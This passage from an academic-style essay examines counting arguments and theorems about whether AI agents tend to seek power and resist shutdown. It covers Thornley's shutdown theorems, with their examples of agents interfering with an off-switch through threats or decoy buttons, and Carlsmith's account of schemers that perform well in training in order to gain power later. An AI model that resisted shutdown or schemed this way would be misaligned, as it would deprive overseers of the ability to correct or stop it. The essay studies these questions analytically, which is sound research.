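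Gillen proposed an environment with a million time steps, in which an agent can make small edits to the world from the start, or first improve its technology and then make bigger edits. He expected most random agents to improve their technology early. Gallow said he had no idea what would happen in this environment, because more plans would begin by gaining power, which makes an agent more likely to choose one of them, but those plans would also leave more to chance, which makes it less likely.

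Gillen replied that even odds between any two plans do not determine how often the best plan includes better technology. In a fair raffle, any two tickets are equally likely to win, but if 99 of the 100 tickets are blue, the winner is probably blue. He also suggested giving the agent the same number of later actions with or without the improvement, so that neither option would be favored just for allowing more plans.

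The disagreement is clearer in a tiny version of that environment. A dial starts at 0, and the agent makes three moves. On the first move, it can turn the dial left or right, leave it alone, or install a motor. On each later move, it can turn the dial left or right or leave it alone. Each turn moves the dial one notch without the motor and ten notches with it. There are 36 possible histories, and nine of them begin with installing the motor.

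If how much the agent likes each history is drawn independently from the same distribution, installing the motor is the best first move 25% of the time, the same as if the best move were picked at random from the four available. But an agent that wants the dial as far right as possible will always install the motor, because the dial can then reach 20 instead of 3, and so will an agent that wants the dial as far left as possible.

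Gallow's analysis therefore depends heavily on the independence condition. Under this condition, an agent that loves having the dial at 20 is no more likely than any other agent to enjoy having it at 10. People's goals are rarely like that. Someone who wants a million dollars would usually be glad to get $900,000, and greater control over the world is useful for goals with this kind of pattern. Gillen is right that the result about pairs does not rule out convergence in his environment, but his own prediction requires goals that follow some pattern. The motor has no advantage for desires as scattered as Sia's.

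### Power as a wider range of lotteries

Tarsney requires any assignment of utilities to outcomes to be as likely as the same utilities shuffled among the outcomes, but he does not assume independence. He also requires the distribution to give some probability to every region, however small, of the space of possible utility functions, so that it rules out no kind of goal in advance. Finally, the probability that the agent values all outcomes equally must be zero, because such an agent would in effect have no goals.

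He then considers an agent that must choose between two branches of a decision tree, and a ranking that places one branch above the other. The ranking is weakly convergent if, under every distribution that meets the three conditions, a random agent is at least as likely to take the higher branch as the lower one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to take the higher branch under every such distribution, and absolutely convergent if the agent takes the higher branch with probability 1.

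Tarsney counts an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. He considers several definitions of "wider" and proves a different result for each.

| Kind of power | What the stronger position offers | How strongly it converges |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery that the weaker position offers, and others too | Strictly |
| Interiority | Every lottery that the weaker position offers, with room to adjust each one in any direction | Absolutely |
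| Permuted inclusion | The same as inclusion, once some outcomes have swapped labels | Weakly |
| Permuted interiority | The same as interiority, once some outcomes have swapped labels | Strictly |

In the simplest case, an agent can keep all its old options and gain new ones. It can't do worse by accepting them, and for some goals it will do better. If the new options are useless to it, it has no preference and chooses by coin toss. Overall, it is more likely than not to choose the position with more options.

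Under interiority, whether an agent wants more money no longer depends on which outcome it happens to like best. Suppose an agent will get outcome A, B or C with equal probability, but more money would let it shift a few percentage points toward any of the three. The money is worth having unless the agent likes all three equally.

Swapping labels, as Turner and colleagues did with rewards, allows comparisons between positions that lead to different outcomes, but the position that confers more power may be no more likely to be chosen. Suppose that going up gives a 1/2 chance of A, a 1/3 chance of B and a 1/6 chance of C. Going down offers a choice of two lotteries over A, B and C, one with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If A and B swap labels, the lottery from going up becomes one of the two available from going down, so going down confers more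 power. But an agent goes up if it prefers A to B and down if it prefers B to A, and these preferences are equally likely. The extra lottery doesn't change this, because it is useful only to agents that would have gone down without it.

### Survival and doing nothing

An agent that no longer exists can't affect anything, so it faces a single lottery over whatever happens next. Tarsney argues that, with "a modicum of idealization", a surviving agent could get that same lottery by doing nothing, and it would have other options too. This makes survival strictly convergent. He thinks it would also meet the more demanding standard of interiority in most cases.

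The same result holds for information, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. It also holds for all-purpose resources such as money and energy, although Tarsney admits that this requires much more idealization.

Gallow had already objected that some definitions make the value of power trivial. Power is useful if an agent can get it without giving anything up, but so are birthday candles, and that is no reason to expect AI systems to stockpile candles. Tarsney accepts that his first two results are elementary but points out that they have consequences for what an agent will risk to gain power. If the stronger position has the advantage of interiority, any agent with goals will accept some small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

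Gallow and Tarsney disagree about whether dying and doing nothing can lead to the same outcome. Gallow counts what Sia did as part of the outcome, so a world where Sia was switched off always differs from one where it stayed on and did nothing, and Sia could prefer either. He thinks we have to allow for such preferences in a real agent. For example, an agent that calculates the digits of pi might not want to pause to repurpose humanity's atoms. Tarsney leaves out preferences about the agent's own actions. He concedes that they would rule out absolute convergence, but he suspects that weaker forms would still hold, since a random agent is as likely to be drawn to power as to be averse to it.

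The example of a robot gardener shows how much this matters. If somebody switches the robot off, the garden stays a lawn. If the robot stays on, it can keep the lawn or plant flowers. Suppose the values it assigns to the outcomes are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, which satisfies both sets of conditions.

Suppose the robot cares only about the garden. Half of such robots prefer flowers, so they stay on. The other half prefer a lawn, which they get whether they are on or off, so they toss a coin. In total, 75% stay on. Now suppose the robot also cares whether it is on. There are three possible histories: off with a lawn, on with a lawn, and on with flowers. Each is the favorite of a third of the robots, so 67% stay on. The table adds a version with ten possible gardens, one of them the lawn, and shows what happens if staying on lowers the robot's utility by 0.01.

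| Percentage of robots that stay on | Cares only about the garden | May also care whether it is on |
|---|---|---|
| Two possible gardens, no cost | 75% | 67% |
| Two possible gardens, small cost | 49% | 66% |
| Ten possible gardens, no cost | 95% | 91% |
| Ten possible gardens, small cost | 89% | 90% |

With two gardens, the tiny drawback of staying on reverses the order. A robot that cares only about the garden and likes lawns has nothing to gain by staying on, so any drawback makes it accept shutdown. With ten gardens, the two assumptions give almost the same answer, because a surviving robot has many more ways to get something it likes.

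So under Gallow's own conditions, survival has better than even odds when there is one plan for shutting down and several for staying on. His even odds are for one particular survival plan against one shutdown plan. The disagreement is therefore smaller than the two conclusions suggest.

Uncertainty can weaken the tendency of Sia, an agent with random desires, to choose survival, but it doesn't eliminate that tendency. Suppose shutdown leads to one known world, while each of ten plans for staying on spreads its probability evenly over its own 100 worlds. If the values Sia assigns to worlds are normally distributed, averaging over 100 of them pulls each plan's expected value toward the mean. Sia then stays on only about 56% of the time, compared with 91% if each plan led to one known world. Tarsney assumes that the agent can always stay on, do nothing, and face the same lottery as if it had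 shut down. On that assumption, uncertainty about the other plans can't make shutdown more attractive than survival.

Real machines don't quite satisfy that assumption. An idle robot uses electricity and takes up space, and people who try to switch it off will react differently if they fail than if they succeed. These differences may be small compared with the benefits of staying on when an agent has many useful things it could do, but they could easily determine whether an agent that has finished its work prefers to stay on.

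### Positions that power cannot rank

Most real choices close off some possibilities and open others, so neither option includes everything the other offers. Tarsney proves that, under his conditions, no single measure of power that ranks any two positions can predict which one an agent with random desires is more likely to choose.

With three outcomes, his proof comes down to a choice between two positions. In one, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other two at 50% each. In the other, it can raise one outcome to 60%, leaving the others at 20% each. An easily pleased agent, which values two outcomes at 1 and the third at 0, prefers to rule out the bad one, because that gives it an expected value of 1 instead of 0.8. An agent that is hard to please, which values one outcome at 1 and the other two at 0, prefers to boost the good one, because that gives it 0.6 instead of 0.5.

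An agent does better to rule out its worst outcome if its middle outcome lies more than a third of the way from the worst to the best in value. If the values are independent and uniform, this is true of two agents in three, but Tarsney's conditions also allow distributions in which nearly every agent's middle outcome falls below that threshold. Predicting the choice therefore requires knowing something about where the agent's goals came from.

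The prediction improves if an agent has a chance at something close to absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent could do better by its own standards than with absolute power, so we don't need to know which kind of power it wants. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive, and an agent might accept large sacrifices or risks to get it unless the alternative is already good. But Tarsney thinks convergence may be of little use for predicting what AI systems will do if they live among many rivals, where nobody can hope for that much control and trying for it is dangerous.

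He leaves open how likely a random agent would be to seek power when success is doubtful and failure would leave it much worse off. He adds that one agent can have power without reducing another's. If friends ordering a pizza would all go along with anyone's suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings. When agents want different things and won't give way, an agent that gains power is more likely to reduce the power of others.

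### Conditions on preferences instead of random goals

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, reaches a related conclusion without using a probability distribution over goals. He proves that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions will often try to influence its own off-switch. He wants designers to build useful agents that don't try to do this, and his theorems show that any such agent must violate at least one of the conditions.

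His first theorem concerns an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to stop people from pressing it, or try to get them to press it. Suppose the probability of shutdown is 50% if the agent leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent a press and 90% if it tries to cause one. If the agent values continuing at 8 and shutdown at 3, the expected value is 5.5 for leaving the button alone, 7.5 for trying to prevent a press and 3.5 for trying to cause one. The agent therefore tries to stop people from pressing the button. If the two values were swapped, it would try to get itself shut down.

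The numbers are only for illustration, because the theorem doesn't require an agent to have a utility function. It requires the agent to think at least one step ahead and to prefer a higher chance of getting the outcome it prefers. The agent's preferences must also be consistent. For example, if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it must prefer X to Z, and adding a third option must not change how it ranks the first two. The agent must not dislike the act of interfering with the button, and interfering must have no effect beyond changing the chance of shutdown.

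This theorem doesn't apply to an agent with no preference about shutdown, so the second theorem is about how often an agent could lack one. Thornley describes an agent whose job is to discover facts. It can have a short run or a long run, discovering from zero to five facts in either, and for runs of the same length it prefers more facts to fewer. That makes 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. Suppose the agent is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with two. Then it must prefer a long run with three facts to that short run. By the same reasoning, the agent can be indifferent between any given short run and at most one long run. It can therefore be indifferent in at most six pairs and has a preference in at least 30.

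This argument also requires completeness, meaning that for any two options the agent either prefers one or regards them as exactly equal. Given completeness, an agent that distinguishes between options finely enough to do its job well will often care whether somebody shuts it down.

The time or energy needed to interfere with shutdown could deter an agent, but the third theorem shows that a more patient agent would give up more to interfere. Suppose the agent would rather discover 101 facts at the next step than 50 facts now, which is not much patience to expect of a useful agent. Suppose also that it gains nothing from an extra step in which it discovers no facts. Then it would give up the 50 facts to postpone shutdown by one step and discover 101 instead.

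These results avoid the main weakness of counting arguments, because they apply to every agent that meets the conditions, however it got its goals. But they don't determine which way the agent will interfere. The fact-finder may well prefer a short run with five facts to a long run with none, in which case it would press its own button. Whether an agent wants to continue depends on its particular goals. A long task usually gives it a reason to, as in the coffee argument, but that reason comes from the task, not from the theorems.

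Thornley considers which of the conditions designers might break. They could train the agent to dislike interfering with the button. But the agent might learn to avoid only the methods it was punished for, and there are many others, including threats, misleading arguments and decoy buttons. Even a general aversion might be too weak to stop the agent when an unusually good opportunity arises. Designers could also make the agent impatient, but that would make it less useful.

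Thornley is also exploring agents that violate completeness. Such an agent might have no preference between a short run and a long one, even after someone adds an extra fact to one of them. An agent that was merely indifferent between the runs would then prefer the one with the extra fact. An agent with incomplete preferences could therefore prefer more facts to fewer when two runs are the same length, without preferring a longer run to a shorter one. Thornley does not claim that this solves the problem. He examines all the conditions and finds none that a useful agent could clearly be trained to violate and whose violation would clearly keep the agent from resisting shutdown.

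## Why the answer depends on how goals are counted

Unlike Thornley's theorems, the results that favor survival rely on a measure over goals, and the prediction can change when the measure does. For example, the robot gardener's chance of staying on depended on whether it might care about being on, even though it could do the same things either way.

An obvious way to choose a measure is to make every possibility equally likely, which is called the principle of indifference. This works well for a fair die, whose six faces are alike except for their numbers, so each gets a probability of 1/6. But the principle can give conflicting probabilities when there are several reasonable ways to divide up the possibilities.

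### Bertrand's paradox

In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a puzzle that shows the problem. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners touching the circle. If you draw a chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, at random, how likely is it to be longer than a side of the triangle?

One method is to pick two random points on the circle and join them. With the triangle turned so that one of its corners sits at the first point, the chord is longer than a side only if the second point falls on the arc between the other two corners. That arc is a third of the circle, so the probability is 1/3.

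Another method is to pick a random radius, then a random point on it, and draw the chord that crosses the radius there at a right angle. A chord through the midpoint of the radius is as long as a side of the triangle, and chords closer to the center are longer. Half of the points therefore give a chord longer than the side, so the answer is 1/2.

We could also pick a random point inside the circle and draw the chord that has this point as its midpoint. The chord is longer than a side if the point lies within half a radius of the center. These points form a smaller circle with a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

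Each method applies the principle of indifference correctly, but to a different quantity. In 1973 the physicist Edwin Jaynes tried to show that Bertrand's puzzle has a single answer. The puzzle doesn't mention the circle's size or position, so he argued that the answer shouldn't depend on them, and he derived 1/2. This is the right answer for someone who throws straws at the circle from far away. But Alon Drory argued in 2015 that the same style of reasoning can produce any of the three answers, depending on the physical procedure. The question has an answer once we specify how the chord is drawn. If you throw a dart and use the point where it lands as the midpoint, you get 1/4, and if you choose the endpoints with a spinner, you get 1/3.

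A counting argument about AI has the same gap if it treats the AI's goal as random without saying what process produces the goal.

### One AI at 90%, 50% and 9%

Suppose an AI can either shut down or bring about any one of nine outcomes in which it keeps running. If each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be its favorite, it avoids shutdown 90% of the time. This is an instance of the simple case from the theorems about random rewards.

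We could instead start with whether the AI prefers to be on or off. If we know of no reason to favor either answer, we give each a probability of 50%.

Now suppose the designers let the AI choose one of 90 farewell messages to leave on the screen when it shuts down. That makes 99 outcomes, nine of which involve continuing. If each outcome is equally likely to be the AI's favorite, the AI avoids shutdown about 9% of the time.

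Two objections to the last two answers seem reasonable to me, but both rely on beliefs about what an AI is likely to care about, which the principle of indifference was supposed to let us do without. The first is that the 50% ignores that a running AI could do nine different things. The second is that the 9% assumes an AI would care as much about the wording of a message as about anything else in the world.

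Dividing the possibilities more finely doesn't change the answer if it splits each one into the same number of parts. If the AI could also choose among 90 messages for each of the nine continuing outcomes, 810 of the 900 outcomes would involve continuing, and the answer would return to 90%. But a more detailed description of the world need not split the possibilities evenly.

Other assumptions give answers in between. Suppose the AI's values follow a normal distribution, and half of the variation in how it values each of the nine continuing outcomes comes from a general liking or disliking for being on, which is the same for all of them. The other half is specific to each outcome. The AI then avoids shutdown about 79% of the time. This figure falls toward 50% as the shared part grows.

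### Dreamland

Thorstad uses a similar redescription against Turner and colleagues' theorem about keeping options open. In Dreamland, Thorstad's variant of the two-room world, many harmless states replace shutdown. An agent in Dreamland can move from any state to any other in one step but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room. The theorem then implies that entering Dreamland is optimal for at least as many permutations of the rewards as entering either room.

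If Dreamland has 27 states where the agent can settle, and the rewards are independent and uniformly distributed, a patient agent ends up in Dreamland about 90% of the time. Thorstad supposes that all 27 states are harmless internal processes, such as counting sheep.

Thorstad thinks defenders of the theorem have two possible replies, both with problems. They can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then the danger is easy to remove, because designers only have to teach their AI systems about Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would not go there, because one way of counting sheep is much like another. Thorstad is quite sympathetic to this second reply. But an agent that values all of Dreamland about equally is treating it as a single state, and the original argument that agents would avoid shutdown depended on counting every state separately.

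I think defenders should give the second reply and explain why it is true. An agent that wants paperclips gets none in any state of Dreamland, while its actions outside Dreamland can produce anywhere from zero to a great many. It therefore has good reason to avoid both Dreamland and shutdown. This explains the difference between the two worlds, but it relies on a claim about what AI systems will want that doesn't follow from the theorem.

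### Goals about whole histories

The theorems in Turner and colleagues' paper are about goals that assign a value to each state. An agent might instead care about the whole sequence of things it sees, or the sequence of things it does. Turner later found that instrumental convergence differs greatly between these cases.

In his example, an agent watches a black-and-white image through a webcam and flips one pixel at each step. If it flips the first pixel on its first move, it "dies", and nothing it does afterward has any effect. If it survives the first move, it can flip any pixel safely from then on.

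One version has four pixels and three moves. The image starts white, and a light shows whether the agent is still in control. The table gives the chance that surviving the first move is best if the agent's values for the different possibilities are drawn independently from the same distribution.

| What the agent's goal is about | Possibilities if it dies | Possibilities if it survives | Chance that survival is best |
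|---|---|---|---|
| The final image | 1 | 8 | 89% |
| The whole sequence of images | 1 | 48 | 98% |
| The whole sequence of its own moves | 16 | 48 | 75% |

The 75% in the last row is what we would get from an agent that chose its first move by rolling a four-sided die. After dying, an agent can still attempt 16 different sequences of moves. These moves change nothing in the image, but an agent that cares about its own moves can prefer one of these sequences to everything else. Turner concludes that instrumental convergence is moderate for goals about states, strong for goals about sequences of observations, and absent for goals that also depend on the agent's actions, for which he says the best behavior will usually look like random twitching.

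The gap between the first two rows widens as the episode gets longer. With 50 moves, there are an enormous number of possible sequences of images but still at most 16 possible final images. An agent with a random goal about sequences would almost never choose to die.

One commenter on Turner's work found it absurd that logging an agent's actions could remove the reason to expect survival. Designers can add such a log to almost any environment, and a security camera pointed at a robot does much the same thing. In the example, they could add a strip below the image that records every attempted move, even after the agent has died. A goal about what the agent sees could then also be a goal about what it does, and the chance that survival is best would fall from 98% to 75%.

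Turner agreed that adding the log removes the tendency for most goals in the enlarged environment. But he argued that the goals we might want to give an agent are much more structured than most, and that few of them would depend on what the log contains, so he still expected to see convergence in practice. This is a sensible answer, but the prediction now depends on which goals people are likely to give an AI. Caring about actions also isn't always odd. Someone who refuses to lie, even when a lie would have good results, has a goal of this kind.

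### Giving simpler goals more weight

Writing down a random goal about histories would take an enormous list, with a separate number for every history. The goals people discuss, such as making as many paperclips as possible, usually take much less to write down. So perhaps a measure over goals should give simpler ones more weight. A standard way to do this is to halve a goal's weight for every additional bit in the shortest computer program that expresses it.

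Giving simpler possibilities more weight also affects other results that average over all possibilities. Under the No Free Lunch theorems, published in 1997, any two optimization methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Gyges notes in *Counting Arguments and AI* that this no longer holds once simpler problems get more weight, because the weighting breaks the symmetry on which the theorems depend. Arguments that permute an agent's rewards also rely on a symmetry. A permuted goal may take many more bits to describe than the original, in which case it should get less weight.

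Turner tried to show that simplicity can't rule out power-seeking. Take any simple goal that leads an agent to accept shutdown, and add an instruction to swap the values of certain outcomes. The result is a goal that leads the agent to avoid shutdown. If the extra instruction takes $K$ bits, then

$$P(\text{avoids shutdown})\;\geq\;2^{-K}\,P(\text{accepts shutdown})$$

With $K=10$, the goals that avoid shutdown have at least 1/1,024 of the weight of those that accept it, which is a very low floor. A critic pointed out that the instruction may have to include a description of the whole environment. That could easily take more than 100 bits, which would put the floor below $2^{-100}$, or less than one in $10^{30}$. Turner corrected the argument, but he still thinks the true share is much higher than the floor because many different swaps would work.

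Simplicity also depends on the programming language used to describe the goals. For any goal, somebody can design a language that describes it in a single bit. If "stay on" takes 10 bits and "shut down" takes 12, the first gets four times the weight of the second, but another language could reverse the figures. Few people would take seriously a language rigged to give one goal a short description, but a goal's length can still differ by a few bits between two natural languages, and each bit changes its weight by a factor of two.

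Simplicity doesn't clearly favor one side either. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is short, and so is "switch yourself off." One commenter suggested that human values take many more bits to specify than the simplest goals that lead to power-seeking, so giving simpler goals more weight should make AI look more dangerous. That seems plausible for a program written from scratch, but it is less clear for a system that has already learned many human concepts, since it may need only a short pointer to them.

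Even a weighting that favors simple goals may not restore convergence for goals about actions. Turner observed that a fairly short program can reward an agent for making any given move at a given time, so favoring simplicity isn't enough to rule out the twitching agents.

Other kinds of structure in how people choose goals can help the defenders. Turner considers an agent whose score is a weighted sum of two resources it has at the end of a game, such as iron and coal. If either weight is positive, a good enough learner stays alive and collects that resource. If both are negative, it has no reason to collect anything. Setting the signs by coin toss would give the agent a reason to collect something 75% of the time. But designers would rarely reward an agent for having less iron, so the true figure for games like this is probably well above 75%.

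### Would almost any measure agree?

In 2026, a writer on an online forum used Bertrand's paradox to criticize the argument that friendly goals are a tiny part of the space of possible goals, so a superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. The writer said that to count goals, we first have to reduce the strange and complicated minds of future AI systems to something simpler that we can measure. A Mercator map makes Greenland look almost as large as Africa, and a convenient description of minds could distort the proportion of friendly goals just as badly.

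The main reply was that the same problem arises in choosing how to spread probability over possible minds. Almost all the choices give a tiny share to minds that value human happiness. To give them a large share, you would have to build very specific information into the measure. The critic imagined all the possible settings of a gigantic neural network's internal numbers. Some settings would produce a superintelligence, but only a vanishing fraction of those superintelligences would be friendly.

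The writer answered that the critic's reply is also a counting argument, except that it counts measures instead of goals. It therefore needs a way to weight measures, and Bertrand's problem comes back. I think this is correct but doesn't fully answer the critic. If every measure that anyone finds reasonable gives about the same answer, we don't need to know which one is right. The critic's real claim is that only contrived measures favor friendly goals, and we can examine that claim without counting measures.

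The better reply was an example about animals. The writer suggested that, of all the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a vanishing fraction would produce one with legs, since most would produce blobs of brain or other thinking tissue. Yet evolution produced legs easily, though someone who knew only that fraction would expect intelligent animals to be legless. We don't know how hard it is to set up a process that produces friendliness as reliably.

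Gyges makes a similar point by comparing the argument to one that creationists use. Creationists calculate that a working protein has odds of about one in $10^{77}$ of forming by chance, and conclude that evolution is impossible. But evolution modifies existing proteins rather than assembling them from scratch. The proteins that let us see red and green are about 96% alike, so evolution needs few changes to get from one to the other, however many useless proteins are possible. Gyges thinks Yudkowsky and Soares make the same mistake when they call it "vanishingly unlikely" that an AI's preferences will match ours, since developers start from human data and existing systems.

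We know that natural selection favors proteins that work, because organisms with broken ones tend to die. To be equally reassured about AI, we would need to know that training favors the goals we want over others that look the same in training. The example of legs doesn't provide that reassurance either, because it shows only that a process can make a rare trait common, and the trait could just as well be one we don't want.

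The two sides in the forum ended closer than they began. The writer accepted that counting provides some evidence, but weaker evidence the further it gets from how developers actually train AI systems. The critic offered admittedly made-up numbers in which a random superintelligent network had almost no chance of being friendly, but one that had gone through both main stages of training had about a 50% chance. By the critic's own account, almost all of the work is in figuring out what training does.

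Their dispute was about what share of possible goals are friendly, but the prediction about greater existence depends on what share survival would serve. A mind can have goals nothing like ours and still have no use for survival, as the twitching agents show. So even if friendly goals have a tiny share under almost every reasonable measure, it doesn't follow that goals survival would serve have a large share under almost every reasonable measure.

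### Counting plans instead of goals

Some people who expect AI to be dangerous say that the danger lies in the plans, so they don't need to count goals. In a 2023 version of this argument, we imagine a list of every plan that would achieve some extraordinarily difficult technological goal, such as running a working copy of a human brain on a computer at high speed. The claim is that if we picked a plan at random, with shorter plans more likely to be picked, carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. This is supposed to follow from the difficulty of the task, whatever the AI is like inside.

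Turner objects that this is no longer instrumental convergence, which says that most goals give an agent reason to do similar things. The new claim, which he calls success-conditioned convergence, is that most plans that succeed at one hard task involve dangerous behavior. This second claim can be true when the first is false, as in a world with a thousand harmless goals and one very hard task that is dangerous to attempt.

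He also argues that the new claim still relies on assumptions about the AI. The world determines which plans would work, but the AI still has to choose among them. Suppose 1,000 plans would achieve a task, and 990 of them begin with gaining control of a power grid. An AI that picks a plan at random will go for the power grid 99% of the time, while an AI that first rules out all such plans never will. Saying that the AI picks at random, or gives shorter plans more weight, is therefore already an assumption about how it makes decisions. Turner and Tadepalli had made a related point about goals, since their theorem applies only to decision procedures that respond to changes in their goals in the right way.

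Facts about the world determine how much restraint lowers an AI's chance of success. If the best plan overall has a 95% chance of success, and the best plan that leaves the power grid alone has a 90% chance, then leaving the grid alone lowers the chance by five percentage points. An AI that cares only about success won't accept this, but an AI that also cares about leaving the grid alone might. Turner accepts that some tasks have no safe plan, in which case the danger comes from the task. At the other extreme, safe plans are as good as any others, and the danger comes entirely from the AI.

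One commenter defended counting plans with an example from physics. Two equal containers of gas are joined by an opening with a sliding door. When you close the door, you can be sure you won't trap more than 55% of the gas on one side, because very few arrangements of the particles are that uneven. A device that watched the particles and moved the door fast enough could in principle sort them, but the count still explains what happens when you close the door without one. The commenter thought the count of dangerous plans might explain what will happen with AI in the same way, and didn't think Turner had ruled this out.

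I don't think he had, but the example also shows what counting needs to work. Counting works for gas because the particles mix thoroughly and nobody closing an ordinary door can choose between their arrangements. A planner does choose between plans, and a good planner picks rare ones all the time. Most sequences of chess moves are terrible, but a chess program still finds good ones.

Turner allows a weaker conjecture, that training an AI very hard for success will tend to produce one that chooses dangerous plans, partly because there are so many of them. If nearly all the plans that work were dangerous, an AI that searched widely and stopped at the first working plan would probably choose a dangerous one. I find this plausible for a system with few goals besides the task, but whether training produces such systems is an empirical question.

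### What a count can still contribute

A count is good evidence when we know that the process makes the possibilities equally likely, as with a fair die or a well-mixed gas. It can also be good evidence when we don't know the process, if every process we consider realistic gives about the same answer. Tarsney's results are useful because he proves them for every distribution over goals that meets his conditions, so the remaining disagreement is about whether those conditions are realistic.

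The AI with nine ways to continue doesn't pass this test, since its chance of avoiding shutdown ranged from 9% to 90%. The range narrows if we assume that the AI cares mainly about the outside world, that it could do many different things there, and that farewell messages don't matter to it. I would then expect the chance to be above 50% under most reasonable measures. But these assumptions describe a particular kind of AI, and somebody has to check whether they are true of the one in question.

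A count can also give us a starting probability, which we then update with other evidence. Suppose we learn something about an AI's training that is twice as likely to be true of an AI that accepts shutdown as of one that avoids it. Someone who started with a 90% chance of avoidance should lower it to about 82%, and people who started at 50% and 9% should move to about 33% and 5%. If the evidence is instead 90 times as likely for an AI that accepts shutdown, the three estimates fall to about 9%, 1% and 0.1%. All three estimates are low after strong evidence, but weak evidence leaves them about as far apart as they were, so when we know very little about an AI, the answer depends almost entirely on how we chose to count.

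Some decisions don't require a precise answer. A company should probably build an off-switch that its AI can't disable, whether the chance that the AI resists shutdown is 9% or 90%. Counting goals gives the company a reason to take resistance seriously even if nobody meant to build an AI that resists. But to estimate how often to expect resistance, the company can't rely on the count and would have to look at how the AI got its goals.

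## From possible goals to the goals that training produces

To estimate how often its AI will resist shutdown, a company needs two probabilities for each goal the AI might have. One is the probability that training produces an AI with that goal. The other is the probability that an AI with that goal will seek greater existence in the situation it faces. Multiplying the two for each goal $g$ and adding up the results gives the overall probability:

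$$P(\text{seeks})=\sum_g P(g\mid\text{training})\;P(\text{seeks}\mid g,\text{situation})$$

Suppose training could produce any of 1,000 goals, and 990 of them would lead an AI to seek survival. If all 1,000 are equally likely, the probability that the AI will seek survival is 99%. If training makes each of the other ten goals 5 times as likely as each of the 990, the probability only falls to about 95%, because the ten have a combined weight of 50 against 990. It falls to 50% if each of the ten is 99 times as likely, and to about 17% if each is 500 times as likely.

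So a large majority of goals can outweigh a mild bias in training but not a strong one. Training could also be biased toward some of the 990, which would raise the figure above 99%.

These numbers assume that an AI with one of the 990 goals always acts on its reason to survive. It might not if, for example, resistance would probably fail and lead its developers to retrain it. If such an AI resists only 30% of the time, the 99% falls to about 30% and the 17% to about 5%.

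A "goal" in the formula has to cover everything the AI values and how much it values each thing. Some trained systems may have no stable goal at all, so the sum needs a separate term for them.

### Carlsmith's count of schemers

The theorems about random rewards and random desires leave out training. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) discusses a counting argument that includes it, because the argument counts only AI systems that do well in training. Carlsmith asks how likely such a system is to be a schemer, meaning one that performs well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems.

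Suppose developers reward an AI for collecting gold coins. An honest AI could do well because it wants gold coins. Another could want round gold objects, if coins are the only ones it meets in training. A third might want the reward itself. Each of these AIs needs a fairly specific goal. A schemer, however, could want paperclips, staples or happiness for the rest of time, since any of these goals could give it a reason to please its trainers now and pursue its real goal later. So "more" possible schemers than non-schemers do well in training, and other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

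Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doesn't rely on it. If Bob's town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, it doesn't follow that he was ten times as likely to eat Chinese food last night, because he may prefer Mexican. Training might likewise be more likely to produce non-schemers, however many kinds of schemer there are. Carlsmith is persuaded instead by a "hazy" version of the argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up a schemer, so he gives the possibility substantial weight without a good reason to think training avoids them. He admits this is informal and unprincipled.

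His estimate of about 25% applies to a model that is somewhat better than human, pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation, and was trained with standard methods on long, varied, real-world tasks.

He also gives a reason not to give large ratios too much weight. Suppose there are $2^{100}$ schemer-like goals for each goal of any other kind. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly makes small adjustments to a network's parameters, its internal numbers, to improve its score. If each adjustment can halve the remaining possibilities, 100 adjustments are enough to cancel the ratio, and Carlsmith's rough understanding is that training a very large model may involve more than a million.

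But the nudges have to favor non-schemers, and they can do so only if schemers score worse. If a schemer and an honest AI give identical answers throughout training, even a million nudges won't favor one over the other. Carlsmith hopes schemers will do slightly worse because they also have to figure out how pleasing their trainers serves their long-term goal and keep checking for chances to escape. Developers could make this extra work a bigger disadvantage by putting models under time pressure.

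The other probability in the formula matters here too. A wide variety of goals leads to scheming only if scheming seems likely enough to work, and an AI with a long-term goal may conclude that it isn't. Carlsmith imagines stacking bricks in a desert for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine keeps rewiring his brain to make him stack better. He might come out caring about bricks instead of the charity. Training might also change a schemer's goal while the schemer plays along, so playing along would fail to protect the goal. Even a goal that survived training would have to last until the AI, or a successor that shared the goal, could gain power.

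### The same argument about memorizing

The best-known attack on this reasoning is a parody by Belrose and Pope (2024) in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. A network has to compute a fairly specific function to do well on problems it has never seen, while a network that has only memorized its training data can do anything at all on new problems. By the same reasoning, there are "more" networks that memorize than generalize, so other things equal we should expect training to produce one that memorizes.

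They work this out for an experiment in which Caballero and colleagues trained a network to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, and the training set contained 992 problems. A function that gets those 992 right can give any of the 19,999 answers to each of the other 99,999,008 problems. About $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ functions fit the training data, and a typical one gets only about 5,000 of the remaining problems right. But networks trained this way learn to add.

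The parody also implies that bigger networks should generalize worse, since they can represent more functions and most functions are bad. But Belrose and Pope report that wider networks usually generalize better than narrow ones, and never worse, at least when researchers adjust the training settings to the width.

Real networks can represent the bad functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by rewarding networks for failing on data outside the training set. The resulting "poisoned" networks were almost perfect on the training data but did no better than chance on new data. Many of them also had parameters close to those of a normal network that got 98.5% of the new data right, so ordinary training passes near many bad solutions and still ends up at a good one.

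Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives three answers to Bertrand's puzzle about chords. They think almost every argument for taking scheming seriously relies on this principle, and they put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Carlsmith's 25% assumes a capable, goal-directed AI that understands its situation, so the two estimates aren't directly comparable, but the gap is too wide for his assumptions to explain all of it.

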